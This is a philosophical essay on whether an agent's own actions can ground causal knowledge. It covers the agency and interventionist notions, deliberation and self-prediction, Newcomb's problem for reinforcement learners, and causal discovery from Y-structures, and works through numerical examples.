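Gijsbers and de Bruin accept Woodward's definition as an account of what "cause" now means, and use agency only to explain how people could have reached it. They distinguish two notions of causation. The agency notion comes from von Wright, but they apply it more narrowly, so that the cause is always a type of action, such as kicking a tree. The interventionist notion is Woodward's, and it also covers causes that are not actions.

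1. An agent with no causal knowledge can use the agency notion to gain justified beliefs.
2. The agency notion is too limited to satisfy the agent, and the interventionist notion is a reasonable way to extend it.
3. Most beliefs that are true on the agency notion can remain true on the interventionist one, and people do in fact accept them.

The agent begins by noticing correlations between its actions and other events. It hears a noise when it claps, some apples fall when it kicks a tree full of them, and the sun tends to set when it yawns. It then tests these correlations by acting when it otherwise would not, or by holding back when it otherwise would act. If it has only kicked trees in the morning, when it was hungry, it starts kicking them at random times of day and finds that apples still fall. It also finds that the sun still sets when it stifles its yawns one evening.

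Gijsbers and de Bruin don't suppose that anyone without a concept of causation runs such tests on purpose. An agent with whims will vary its behaviour without meaning to.

They say that the tests justify the agent's beliefs because a correlation that survives a change in behaviour raises the probability of a causal link. Suppose the agent starts out undecided, giving a 50% chance that its kicks bring down apples. If they do, the correlation has a 95% chance of surviving when it kicks at random times. If they don't, the chance is 20%. When the correlation survives, the agent should become about 83% confident that its kicks work:

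(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Suppose gusts of wind shake the trees and also put the agent in the mood for kicking, even at times that seem random to it. The correlation would then probably survive even if the kicks did nothing. If the probability of that were 90% instead of 20%, the agent should be only about 51% confident. So how much the agent learns from its test depends on how often its whims share a cause with the results.

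### From actions to other events

An agent with only the agency notion cannot reason about chains of events. Suppose it knows that kicking the tree makes apples fall, and it notices that birds leave when apples fall. To conclude that it can scare off the birds by kicking the tree, it needs the step that falling apples scare birds. The cause in that step is not an action, so the agency notion does not apply to it.

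The agent could drop the requirement that causes be actions and count any correlation as causal, but it would often be wrong, because events that are not actions often share a common cause. For example, a high wind might both bring down the apples and drive away the birds. According to Gijsbers and de Bruin, the agent needs something that changes the apples as an action would, independently of the wind and without affecting the birds except through the apples. Making these requirements precise leads to Woodward's definition of an intervention.

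The agent can check whether a kick qualifies by using what it already knows about its actions. It knows that kicking makes apples fall. To find out whether the kick itself scares the birds, it can kick a tree that has no apples. If the birds stay, the noise and shaking probably don't drive them off, and the agent has some reason to think the falling apples do. It has then learned about a cause that is not an action by combining two facts about its own actions. This inference assumes that birds in a tree without apples respond to the noise and shaking as they would in a tree with apples, which the agent could test further but never completely.

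An agent could move in this way from a cruder notion of causation to Woodward's, as Gijsbers and de Bruin's reply to Baumgartner requires. They add that the two notions must be related in meaning, because it would be puzzling if people had begun with a notion based only on probabilities and ended up with one based on interventions. They speculate in a footnote that animism, the belief that natural objects are persons, might have been an intermediate stage in which people recognised causes outside human action but still thought of them as agents.

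They present all this as a reconstruction. They doubt that anyone's thinking divides neatly into two stages, though they cite studies of infants as evidence that it develops in roughly this order.

### The neuroscientist and the beep

The third claim depends on a premise about the world. Gijsbers and de Bruin say that our actions, especially experimental ones that break with habit, almost never share a cause with their apparent results. In their example, someone gets up at sunrise, just as the birds start singing, and might think that getting up makes the birds sing. The correlation will disappear if the person tries getting up at other times.

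Gijsbers and de Bruin accept that the premise could have been false, and describe a case in which it is. Whenever your brain is in a certain state, B, you raise your hand five seconds later. A neuroscientist monitoring your brain has arranged for a beep to sound six seconds after each occurrence of B. You hear a beep one second after you raise your hand, and wrongly conclude that raising your hand causes the beep. They think such cases are rare because brain states have few noticeable effects except through actions.

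The example also shows a weakness in their test. Getting up at odd hours works because the sun does not influence the person's whims, but raising your hand at odd moments would not expose the neuroscientist if B came before your whims as well as your habits. Breaking a habit separates an agent's action from the habit's usual triggers, but not from whatever made the agent break the habit.

Other tests would work by changing the movement from outside your brain. If a friend lifted your hand while your brain was not in state B, there would be no beep. If the friend held your arm down just after B, the beep would sound anyway.

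Whether the mistake would matter depends on what produces B. If deciding to raise your hand produces it, you can get a beep whenever you want one, and your only error is thinking that the movement of your hand causes it. If B arises by itself and produces the decision, the beep was already going to happen when you decided.

### How often do actions share causes with their results?

Cheryl's bananas are a more ordinary exception than the beep. She cannot feel her potassium deficiency, so it might cause her to eat a banana on impulse, at a time when she normally wouldn't, without her knowing that it did. The premise is more plausible for apples and light switches than for an agent's own health or mood. It is least reliable there, where the agent most wants to know, because a bodily state can influence both what the agent does and how it later feels.

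Strandin suggests why the premise might usually be true. An agent whose decisions were open to every influence around it would decide badly, so agents tend to have decision mechanisms that are partly closed off. In people, the skull blocks many outside influences, and most of those that reach the brain come through the senses. An agent would therefore usually know if a nearby event had prompted its action. Cheryl would be an exception because her deficiency reaches her brain through her blood.

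This leaves causes in the distant past, which the agent may have forgotten or never known about. Strandin argues that their influence fades, because each step in a causal chain picks up unrelated influences of its own. Suppose each step has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and that an action and its apparent result are each ten steps from a common cause. In a simple linear model, the correlation between them would be

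0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

An agent that found a much stronger correlation would have reason to look for another explanation. Strandin assumes that nothing along the way amplifies the signal, and he thinks amplifiers are unusual in nature. They may be more common in human life. A calendar can coordinate the actions of thousands of people for centuries, and a household's wealth can influence its choices and its children's prospects for generations.

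Some actions are also much easier to vary than others. An agent can kick a tree on a whim fifty times in an afternoon, but few parents choose a school on a whim, and hardly any do so often enough to compare the results. Papineau objects that choices are not generally independent of the other causes of their results, and his objection is therefore strongest for large decisions. Gijsbers and de Bruin need this independence only for enough small actions to get causal knowledge started.

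### Does the agent have to know the premise?

If an agent had to establish the premise before learning anything, the regress would return, because the premise is about the causes of the agent's actions. Gijsbers and de Bruin say only that the premise happens to be mostly true. They treat beliefs based on the agency notion as justified until something counts against them.

Strandin is more explicit about why this could be enough. He applies a reliabilist standard of knowledge, on which the source of a belief must be reliable but the agent need not know that it is. He thinks that people's sense of agency, their feeling of controlling events through what they do, could meet this standard for some simple causal facts. An example is a player who presses an unfamiliar button in a computer game to find out what it does. Strandin calls his account partly speculative and says he knows of no research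 on how reliable the sense of agency is in such cases.

On either account, the agent can begin without causal knowledge, but its way of learning still builds in a causal assumption, as the epsilon-greedy learner's rule did. In the apple example, the assumption was that the correlation had only a 20% chance of persisting if the kicks did nothing. Such an agent will learn well where its whims rarely share causes with their results, but badly where something hidden, such as a neuroscientist, often causes both.

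The assumption does not have to be permanent. An agent that has learned a lot about food and illness from its actions might eventually discover potassium deficiencies and come to doubt its earlier conclusions about bananas. It would be using beliefs gained under the assumption to find exceptions to the assumption. This would not prove that the assumption was generally true, since an agent whose actions were badly confounded might never find the exceptions.

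### Can "doing" be primitive?

Gijsbers and de Bruin treat "doing" as a primitive, undefined notion. For them, "she kicks the tree" does not mean that a mental state of hers caused her foot to move, or that she intervened on her foot in Woodward's sense. Hausman would object that to affect something *is* to have a causal influence on it. Gijsbers and de Bruin can accept that kicking involves causation, because they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. They need only say that an agent can kick, and can notice what follows, without using the concept of causation.

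This works only if the list of primitive doings is short. People air a room by opening a window, and open the window by turning its handle. If "airing the room" counted as a primitive doing, an agent that knew it was airing the room would already know that open windows let in fresh air, which is the kind of fact it is supposed to learn. Von Wright called an action "basic" if the agent does not perform it by doing something else. Turning one's hand is basic, because nobody turns a hand by deliberately sending signals along the nerves. An agent that started with only basic actions would have to discover even that its kicks reach the tree.

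The agent must also be able to tell what it does from what merely happens to it. Strandin gives the example of a passenger who sees a driver's hands and the steering wheel moving together. The passenger cannot tell by looking whether the hands are turning the wheel or a self-driving car is turning the wheel and moving the hands with it. The driver can tell, because a wheel that resists the hands feels different from one that pulls them along. This feeling gives the driver information about what is causing what, without inference from earlier causal knowledge.

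The sense of having done something can also be wrong. Strandin notes that some people with schizophrenia have too strong a sense of agency, while people with alien hand syndrome have too little. An agent with too strong a sense of agency would record events it had not produced as its own actions, and those events could share causes with whatever followed them, as a falling barometer does with a storm.

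## Does choosing an action make it independent of the world's other causes?

An agent that can tell its own actions from other events may still not know what prompted those actions. Some philosophers think this matters less than it seems, because anyone deciding what to do has to treat the choice as having no prior causes. If they are right, a deliberate action is exogenous from the agent's own point of view, even if the agent didn't choose it at random.

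### The deciding agent's point of view

In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey called his present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". He meant that, to the person deciding, whatever they might now do is irrelevant to the probability of any past event. Other people can treat the action as evidence about the past, and so can the person who acted, later. While deciding, that person only considers what would follow from each option.

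The earlier agent's joints ache slightly when air pressure falls, so it pushes a barometer's dial down on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of other days. For an observer who knows this, seeing a push raises the probability of low pressure from 30% to 63%. On Ramsey's view, the agent should not think, while deciding, that pushing the dial would make low pressure more likely.

In *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, Price traces this to a conflict between knowing what you will do and choosing it. It would be odd to say that you know how you will vote but are still making up your mind. He credits Ramsey with extending the point from knowledge to weaker evidence, so that an agent making a decision must regard its action as independent of everything it already knows.

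Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, supports this with an argument adapted from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Suppose an agent believes that it pushes the dial down only when pressure is low, then reads high pressure on a gauge. It can push the dial down anyway, which would make the belief false. Price concludes that an agent still deciding what to do can't treat its action as correlated with anything it could find out beforehand.

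This doesn't cover what the agent can't find out. Dummett pointed out that people can coherently think they affect the past, as long as they can't learn about the relevant part of it before they act. Price accepts this as a correction to Ramsey, who thought people couldn't affect any of the past.

The argument also concerns what would happen if the agent knew of a correlation and set out to break it. Cheryl, whose potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and get migraines, could take a blood test every morning and do the opposite of what the result predicts. But she doesn't take the test, and the deficiency goes on influencing what she eats. An older argument, the "tickle defence", doesn't help her because she feels no craving. If the deficiency worked through a craving, then once she had noticed it and taken it into account, eating the banana would give her no further evidence about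 her potassium.

Ramsey remarked that we can later read our own actions as signs of the past. This matters for learning because an agent that looks back over its record is in the position of an observer. Storms followed 54% of the aching agent's pushes because many of those pushes were signs of low pressure. If the agent treats today's choice as independent of the pressure, it should expect a storm with probability 31%. On Ramsey's view, this second probability is the one the agent needs, but the agent can't read it off its record.

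### Betting on your own choice

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that people deciding between options should not assign probabilities to those options. Philosophers call this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction." Levi (2007) argues for it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* by considering a bet.

Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee and prefer tea. Someone offers you a ticket that pays £10 if you choose tea. You can buy the ticket and then choose tea, so you profit at any price below £10. If the most you would pay measures how likely you think you are to choose tea, you must be certain that you will. But then coffee is no longer a real possibility for you, and you have nothing left to decide. Principles of rational choice would then never rule out an option that was still open. To avoid this result, Levi gives up assigning probabilities to the options you are choosing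 between. He thinks these probabilities are useless for deciding, though having them isn't contradictory.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that being willing to buy the ticket *and* choose tea is different from being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Someone who doubted that they would choose tea might refuse the ticket. Levi replied that a person with such doubts is predicting their own behaviour and is not, at that moment, deciding.

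Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). Suppose that on Monday you think you have a 50% chance of ordering red wine on Friday. According to the thesis, this probability vanishes when you start deciding on Friday and a new one appears when you finish, although neither change follows the usual rule for updating probabilities on evidence. You would also lose the probabilities of other events that depend on your choice. If Hájek's wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, the thesis implies that he can't say how likely she is to worry while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy. Hájek also finds it strange that onlookers may assign a probability to your choice when you may not, since you usually have better evidence about your own mind.

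Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. An airport arrivals board briefly shows no arrival time while it refreshes, and a detective thinking through new evidence has no settled opinion to report. Liu and Price also explain why you might lack a probability that onlookers have. If someone asks what you are going to order, you normally answer by deciding, not by studying yourself as an onlooker would. They accept that the thesis fails if "probability" includes a forecast you made yesterday, or if "agent" includes a phone in your pocket that predicts your orders. James Joyce rejects the thesis but agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

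Even if Levi is right, choices may not be exogenous. He allows an agent to consider how probable other things are *given* each option, and low pressure could be more probable given a push than given no push. He treats a theory in which the state of the world is independent of the action as a special case. An agent's probabilities for its own actions can also be useful afterwards, even if they are useless for choosing. To correct its record, the aching agent would need to know that it had been four times as likely to push the dial on low-pressure days.

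The thesis also doesn't imply that *other people* can't predict the agent. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that even someone with full information about a free agent that does not randomise can't always predict what it will do.

### Deciding as intervening

Perhaps a decision is exogenous because deciding is itself an intervention. This idea bears on the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory weights each possible outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the option, so it favours the option that would be the best news. Causal decision theory evaluates an option only by what it would cause.

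Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute comes from confusing an event with an action to bring about that event. In the barometer example, the probability of a storm is 66% given that the dial is down, but 31% given that someone has intervened to put it down. An evidential theorist who conditions on the intervention will agree with the causal theorist that pushing the dial is harmless. Hitchcock (2016) extends this approach to stranger cases, such as agents who consult crystal balls or meet time travellers.

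Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that one can calculate the effect of an intervention by ordinary conditioning, provided one uses all the evidence. Someone who observes X = x learns only that it is true, while someone who intervenes also learns that they *made* it true, and so that the background causes are unchanged. Conditioning on all of this gives the same formula as for an action decided by a coin, Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u), where u is a setting of the background causes, and so gives 31% for the dial. Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory that takes all of the agent's evidence into account.

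The formula uses P(u), the ordinary frequency of each setting, rather than P(u | x), its frequency when the agent acts. This is correct only if the background causes did not influence the action. The aching agent does make the dial go down, but more often when pressure is low. If it knew this about itself and used all its evidence, it would expect storms after 54% of its usual pushes. So the agent can infer the 31% figure from "I made it true" only if it also assumes that it was not responding to the pressure.

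### A learner that believes its own guesses

Machines that learn by imitation can go wrong if they don't treat their own actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues give an example in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A program watches many rounds and learns to predict both what the expert will do and what the opened box will contain.

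The program predicts well as long as it only watches the expert. When the expert opens box 1, the program correctly infers that the prize is there. When the program has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is, it gives each box a probability of 1/2, as it did when predicting the expert, and picks one at random. If it then treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

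The mistake is to use P(prize in 1 | open 1), which is 1 in the expert's record, instead of P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)), which is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a learner can't learn from its own actions, only from their effects. The program should leave its beliefs about the boxes unchanged when it acts, and revise them once it sees a prize or a frog.

They also tried both methods on a bandit problem, with three runs of 20 rounds each. When the program treated its past actions as evidence, it chose the same inferior action in 19 rounds of one run, settled mostly on another inferior action in a second, and found the best action in the third. When it treated its actions as interventions, it explored more and was choosing the best action by the end of all three runs.

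Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, shows how an action can teach a learner something even though the action itself is not evidence. A learner gives equal odds to two hypotheses: the weather moves the barometer, or the barometer moves the weather. Each reading usually goes with one kind of weather. If the learner merely observes a reading and then the weather, the odds stay equal, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. Suppose instead that it sets the reading itself, and weather of the other kind follows. This has a probability of 1/2 if the weather moves the barometer and 1/4 if the barometer moves the weather. The first hypothesis therefore rises to

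(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

Setting the barometer left the odds at 1/2. They changed only when the learner saw the weather.

The rule depends on the program choosing without access to the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues note that the right inference would be different if opening a box came first and determined where the prize went. The rule can also waste information if it is applied too broadly. In the greedy casino, for example, a gambler's inclination is evidence about the chances of winning, so the gambler should treat the inclination as an observation and only the play decided by a coin as an intervention.

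### How could an agent tell an action from an observation?

To follow Ortega's rule, a learner has to know which events are its actions. Engineers usually decide this in advance by placing the learner outside the model of the world, so the model includes no causes for its actions. Ortega asks how a subject without this help could tell its actions from other events, whether it would have to learn the criterion, and whether it would gain anything by distinguishing itself from the world.

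Treating an event as an action changes the subject's beliefs in a way that removes evidence about whether the event was already independent. Before setting the barometer, the subject may have thought a low and a high reading equally likely. Afterwards, its revised probabilities make the reading independent of everything that came before. The subject can't recover the original probabilities from the revised ones, so it can't use the original ones to check whether the reading was independent all along. Ortega adds that actions have a double nature. The subject treats them as independent of earlier causes, but they come from its own decision processes, which it doesn't directly control. He thinks the subject could classify an event without ambiguity only if it had no competing explanation for it.

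Animal nervous systems may solve part of this problem. *Shaking the foundations* mentions that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. The copy identifies a movement as the animal's own, but not what prompted the command. An agent could have a perfect copy of every command to push the dial and still be pushing it because the pressure made its joints ache.

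### Newcomb's problem

In most of these examples, an agent that discovered the hidden influence could stop responding to it. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the agent's way of choosing is part of the problem. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right about 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

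If an agent tries to learn from experience which choice yields more, its conclusion will depend on how it chooses while learning and on what the predictor can foresee.

| How the agent chooses | Average from the closed box alone | Average from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| By a coin the predictor can't foresee | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| By a settled habit the predictor knows | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| By a coin the predictor foresees 99% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 |

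The first row assumes that the predictor, unable to foresee the coin, fills the closed box half of the time. The box is then full equally often whichever way the coin lands, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The agent would need very many rounds to see this in the average payoffs, because the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Even after 2 million rounds of each choice, the measured difference between the averages would typically be off by about $500. The agent could learn much faster by noting what was in the closed box each time. When the box is full, taking both pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and when it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing.

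In the second row, agents with a habit of taking one box find it full 99% of the time and average $990,000. Agents with a habit of taking both find it full only 1% of the time:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The coin record measures how much the extra box adds when the choice and the contents are unconnected, while the habit record measures how well agents with each habit do, including the habit's effect on the prediction.

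A causal decision theorist regards the habit record as confounded because the habit influences both the choice and the contents of the box, just as household wealth influences both the choice of school and the exam results. By the time you choose, the million is either there or not, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case. The philosopher David Lewis held this view and said that the predictor had rewarded one-boxers in advance.

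An evidential decision theorist thinks the habit record is the relevant one, because you are choosing as you usually do, not by flipping a coin. Your choice is therefore evidence of what the predictor expected, whereas choices made by coin are not. Evidential theorists also object that if causal theorists were so rational, they would be rich. Lewis considered the debate a standoff.

The two sides can agree about some experiments. Suppose an agent tosses a coin once to decide which habit to adopt, then keeps the habit long enough for the predictor to learn it. Taking one box would earn $979,000 more per round on average than taking both. The coin makes the habit exogenous and the habit influences later predictions, so even a causal theorist should accept that adopting the one-box habit is a means to getting rich. The two sides still disagree about what to do once the predictor has filled the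 box, when a causal theorist would break the habit to gain another $1,000.

Levi doesn't think Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. Suppose we know only that 99% of the predictor's predictions of each kind come true. To work out how likely you are to get the million if you take one box, you also need to know how often the predictor predicts that people will take one box. If that happens only 1% of the time, then people take one box about 2% of the time, and only half of them get the million. But these figures imply a probability for your own choice, which Levi thinks you should not have while deciding. This difficulty doesn't arise if we know from the predictor's record how often people who took one box got the million, as we do in Price's version.

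### Using the coin to settle the argument

Price thinks that random choice can show which kind of Newcomb problem an agent faces. In the third row of the table, the predictor is a seer who foresees even how the coin will land. Both sides can agree that agents whom the coin assigns to take one box will get rich. Price would say that the choice causes the contents of the box, although the contents came first. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, point out that causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box too.

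Price recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the presence of the million is not correlated with choices made by coin toss. He thinks this is the case with realistic predictors, because they would do badly at predicting random choices. He treats a gene that causes both smoking and cancer in the same way. If a coin toss decided who smoked, the people assigned not to smoke would carry the gene as often as anyone else, so not smoking does not help a person avoid the gene.

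This advice relies on Price's claim that a deciding agent may treat its choice as if it were random. The claim is hardest to accept when the predictor knows the agent's habits. If the closed box were transparent, you could look inside and take both boxes whatever the predictor had expected. But when you cannot see the prediction, you cannot deliberately defy it, and the predictor may have foreseen your deliberation. The predictor was right 99% of the time about people who were all deliberating, which suggests that deliberation alone does not make a choice unpredictable, even if each person had to regard the choice as open.

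### Learning against a predictor

Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error, usually assumes that the world does not respond to the learner's policy (its rule for choosing actions). Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They study value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and favour the action with the highest estimate. An epsilon-greedy learner is one example.

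Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can't settle on a policy unless it is "ratifiable", meaning that it chooses only actions that are best given that the learner has that policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable when the predictor knows the policy but can't foresee individual departures from it. The closed box is then full, so taking both would pay $1,000 more. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because the closed box is then empty and taking it alone would pay nothing. The learner can therefore settle on taking both boxes, which earns $1,000 a round, but not on taking one, which earns $1,000,000.

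It doesn't follow that the learner will end up there. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner usually takes one box, and a predictor who knows this fills the closed box. On exploratory rounds the learner sometimes takes both. After 50 such rounds, taking both has averaged $1,001,000, against $1,000,000 for one box, so the learner changes its habit. The predictor now leaves the closed box empty, and the next time the learner takes both it gets only $1,000. The average for taking both falls to about $981,000, and the learner goes back to one box. It won't change its habit again until it has taken both boxes more than 1,000 times in total. If it explores by taking both on one round in 20, that will take about 19,000 more rounds.

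This learner earns nearly a million a round, but its tally does not measure the effect of either choice. The results for taking only the closed box all come from rounds when the predictor had filled it, while the results for taking both boxes include a round when it was empty. A learner that started with the habit of taking both would get nothing when it tried the closed box alone, and would never have a reason to change.

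Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases the learner normally can't converge to it, and so never settles on any policy. This might happen, for example, if a predictor puts a prize in whichever of two boxes it expects the learner *not* to choose. As soon as the learner favours the left box, the predictor puts the prize in the right one, so an epsilon-greedy learner will keep switching between them.

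A learner could avoid some of these problems by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) draws this lesson from Bell and colleagues' results. The agent would keep each policy long enough for the predictor to respond to it, then compare what the policies earned, as in the experiment where a coin toss chooses the habit. It would then see the advantage of habitually taking one box, which it would miss by exploring one action at a time.

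The source of the rewards matters too. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases it on the expected value of the agent's action. The agent's decision theory governs how it pursues a high score, while the overseer's governs how the score is calculated. If the overseer calculates evidentially, taking one box could score 990,000 and taking both 11,000. An agent that explored by tossing a coin would then see higher scores for taking one box, even if the coin had no connection with the boxes' contents.

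## Can an agent check from data whether its actions are exogenous?

An agent may not know what prompted its actions, but it can record some of the circumstances in which it acted. Under two assumptions that link causal graphs to data, the correlations in such a record can sometimes show that no hidden cause influenced both the action and the result.

### The Markov and faithfulness conditions

*A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) defines the Markov and faithfulness conditions. The Markov condition applies to a graph that includes every common cause of its variables. It requires each variable to be independent of everything except its own effects once we hold its direct causes fixed. In the barometer example, this implies that the dial and the storm are independent at any given pressure. The faithfulness condition rules out any other independences,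 so variables are correlated unless the Markov condition implies that they aren't.

Papineau replaces the Markov condition with a similar rule, which he names after the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and which says that if two things are correlated, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. Faithfulness lets us infer that if two things are not correlated, then neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

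Together, these rules can sometimes determine the direction of a causal arrow. In Papineau's example, anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. Anxiety and weight would be correlated if high blood pressure caused both, or if one affected the other through blood pressure. So high blood pressure causes neither.

These correlations don't establish that anxiety raises blood pressure, because social class might influence both and produce the same correlations. This pattern among three variables therefore shows what the middle one doesn't cause without identifying its causes.

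### A pattern that excludes a hidden common cause

A fourth variable can fill this gap. Suppose an agent wants to know whether walking home from work (X) helps it sleep well (Y). It records whether the bus is cancelled (W1) and whether a friend suggests walking (W2), both of which influence its choice. It doesn't record a third influence. Each of the three is present on half of all days, independently of the other two. The agent walks if at least two of them are present. It sleeps well after 70% of the days when it walks and 30% of the days when it doesn't.

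Here are two explanations for these figures. In the first, the third influence is a whim that has nothing to do with sleep, and walking raises the chance of sleeping well from 30% to 70%. In the second, the third influence is plenty of energy. The agent sleeps well after 90% of its energetic days and 10% of its other days, and walking makes no difference. The table shows how often it would sleep well in each case.

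| | Third influence is a whim | Third influence is energy |
|---|---|---|
| Walks, bus cancelled | 70% | 63% |
| Walks, bus running | 70% | 90% |
| Doesn't walk, bus cancelled | 30% | 10% |
| Doesn't walk, bus running | 30% | 37% |

If the agent walks even though the bus is running, both of the other influences must be present, so it has plenty of energy. On days when it walks and the bus is cancelled, it has plenty of energy only two thirds of the time. So among the days when the agent walks, whether the bus is running is evidence about its energy, and therefore about how well it will sleep. Whether the bus is running is also evidence about the whim, but the whim doesn't affect sleep. The agent can therefore tell the two explanations apart without measuring its energy or even suspecting that energy matters.

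The general argument has three steps.

1. W1 and W2 are uncorrelated overall but correlated once one holds X fixed. Among the days when the agent walks, for example, the friend suggested it on two thirds of those with a cancelled bus and all of those with a running one. Under the two conditions, this shows that X causes neither W1 nor W2.
2. W1 is correlated with Y, but X screens off the correlation. This is possible only if X causes W1 or Y. It doesn't cause W1, so it causes Y.
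3. If X and Y had a hidden common cause, W1 would be correlated with Y once one held X fixed, as in the last column of the table. It isn't, so they have no such cause.

The graph is called a Y-structure because it has two arrows into X and one out of it. Mani and colleagues show that no graph with a hidden common cause of X and Y implies the same independences. Mooij and Cremers, in *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms*, give a short proof that P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X) in this case. The agent can then learn the effect of X on Y from its ordinary choices as well as it could if it had set X by coin toss.

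W1 and W2 don't have to cause X, since each could just share a cause with it. X also only needs to screen off one of them from Y. In this "extended" Y-structure, the other variable can stay correlated with Y when X is held fixed, but only if it shares a hidden cause with Y and doesn't itself affect X or Y.

An agent that already knows its walks don't affect the buses may not need the friend. *Causal discovery under a confounder blanket* (2022) gives a rule that needs only one such influence, provided it is already known to come before X and Y in the causal order. That ordering is a causal assumption, although the timetable may make it easy to accept.

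The record might also be a biased selection of days, for example if the agent tended to forget to write in its diary after a late walk and a bad night. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) notes that earlier work showed that a Y-structure rules out confounding when there is no selection bias. It proves that the extended pattern still shows that X causes Y when selection bias may be present.

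### When influences cancel

Faithfulness can fail. Papineau cites an example from Germund Hesslow, in which birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would be uncorrelated with thrombosis.

A confounded action can also look exogenous when effects cancel out. Suppose the agent's chance of sleeping well starts at 10%. Having plenty of energy adds 40 percentage points, a cancelled bus adds 20 and the friend's suggestion adds 20, while walking adds nothing. The agent will sleep well after 70% of its walks and on 30% of other days, regardless of the bus and the friend's suggestion. This record is identical to the one it would have if walking worked, so the agent would wrongly conclude that walking helps, and more days of the same record would not correct the mistake.

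Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation is a practical problem. If a cancelled bus added 15 points instead of 20, days with and without a bus would differ by only 5 points. The agent would need about five years of daily records to distinguish this difference clearly from chance. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) notes that causal inference becomes possible if one can reliably infer the independences from data. Reliability is hard to guarantee, because a very weak correlation looks like none. Mooij and Cremers's method makes fewer errors as the data grow, but nobody can tell in advance how much data is enough.

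Mooij and Cremers tested the method on simulated networks, with 3,000 observations of each. In networks of 10 variables, 93% of the causes it identified from Y-structures were real, compared with 23% for random guessing, but it found only about 1% of the real causes. In networks of 50 variables, only 51% of the causes it identified were real, and it predicted the results of interventions slightly worse than a rule that always predicted no effect. Adding variables creates more paths between any four of them, which may make near-cancellations more common. The method is therefore more promising for an agent in a simple setting than for one whose choices have dozens of interacting influences.

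### Papineau's theory

If correlations can reveal causes, causation may just be a pattern of correlations, a view Papineau once held but now rejects. One version, which he adapts from Daniel Hausman, defines A as a cause of B if A is correlated with B, everything correlated with A is correlated with B, and something correlated with B isn't correlated with A. This definition uses no causal words, so it would avoid the circle in Woodward's definitions.

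Papineau's counterexamples include correlations without causal links. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for two centuries, so they are correlated across years, although neither affects the other and they need not have a common cause. Selecting on a common effect can also create a correlation. Among people with the same high blood pressure, those who are less anxious tend to be heavier, even if anxiety and weight are unrelated in the whole population. Defenders of the probabilistic view can try to exclude such correlations, but they have to do so without using causal terms.

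Papineau considers the pill example more damaging. Its correlations fit a false graph in which the pill and thrombosis are independent causes of pregnancy. A researcher may reasonably ignore such an unlikely coincidence. But the coincidence is possible, and it would have to be impossible if causation were simply the pattern of correlations.

His own theory explains causation by laws instead. For blood pressure, the laws might be:

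weight = e₁

anxiety = e₂

blood pressure = a × weight + b × anxiety + e₃

The e terms are outside inputs, which cover everything the equations leave out. As with the gardener's equations for leaf and fruit, one can rearrange these so that weight and anxiety depend on blood pressure. The rearranged equations will fit the same data, but their inputs will be correlated with one another. Only the original order has independent inputs, so Papineau takes it to be the causal order. He proposes that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws with probabilistically independent inputs. X is an ancestor of Y if Y depends on X directly or through intermediate steps.

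This theory explains why the two rules for inferring causes work. In a system with independent inputs, quantities that depend on entirely separate sets of inputs can't be correlated, so correlated quantities must be linked. Linked quantities will usually be correlated too, but their influences can cancel, as in the pill example. The theory also explains why the other correlations mislead. The laws for bread prices and sea levels connect each year's values to the previous year's, but don't connect the two quantities within a year. Selecting people by blood pressure makes the inputs for anxiety and weight correlated, so the selected group no longer fits a system with independent inputs.

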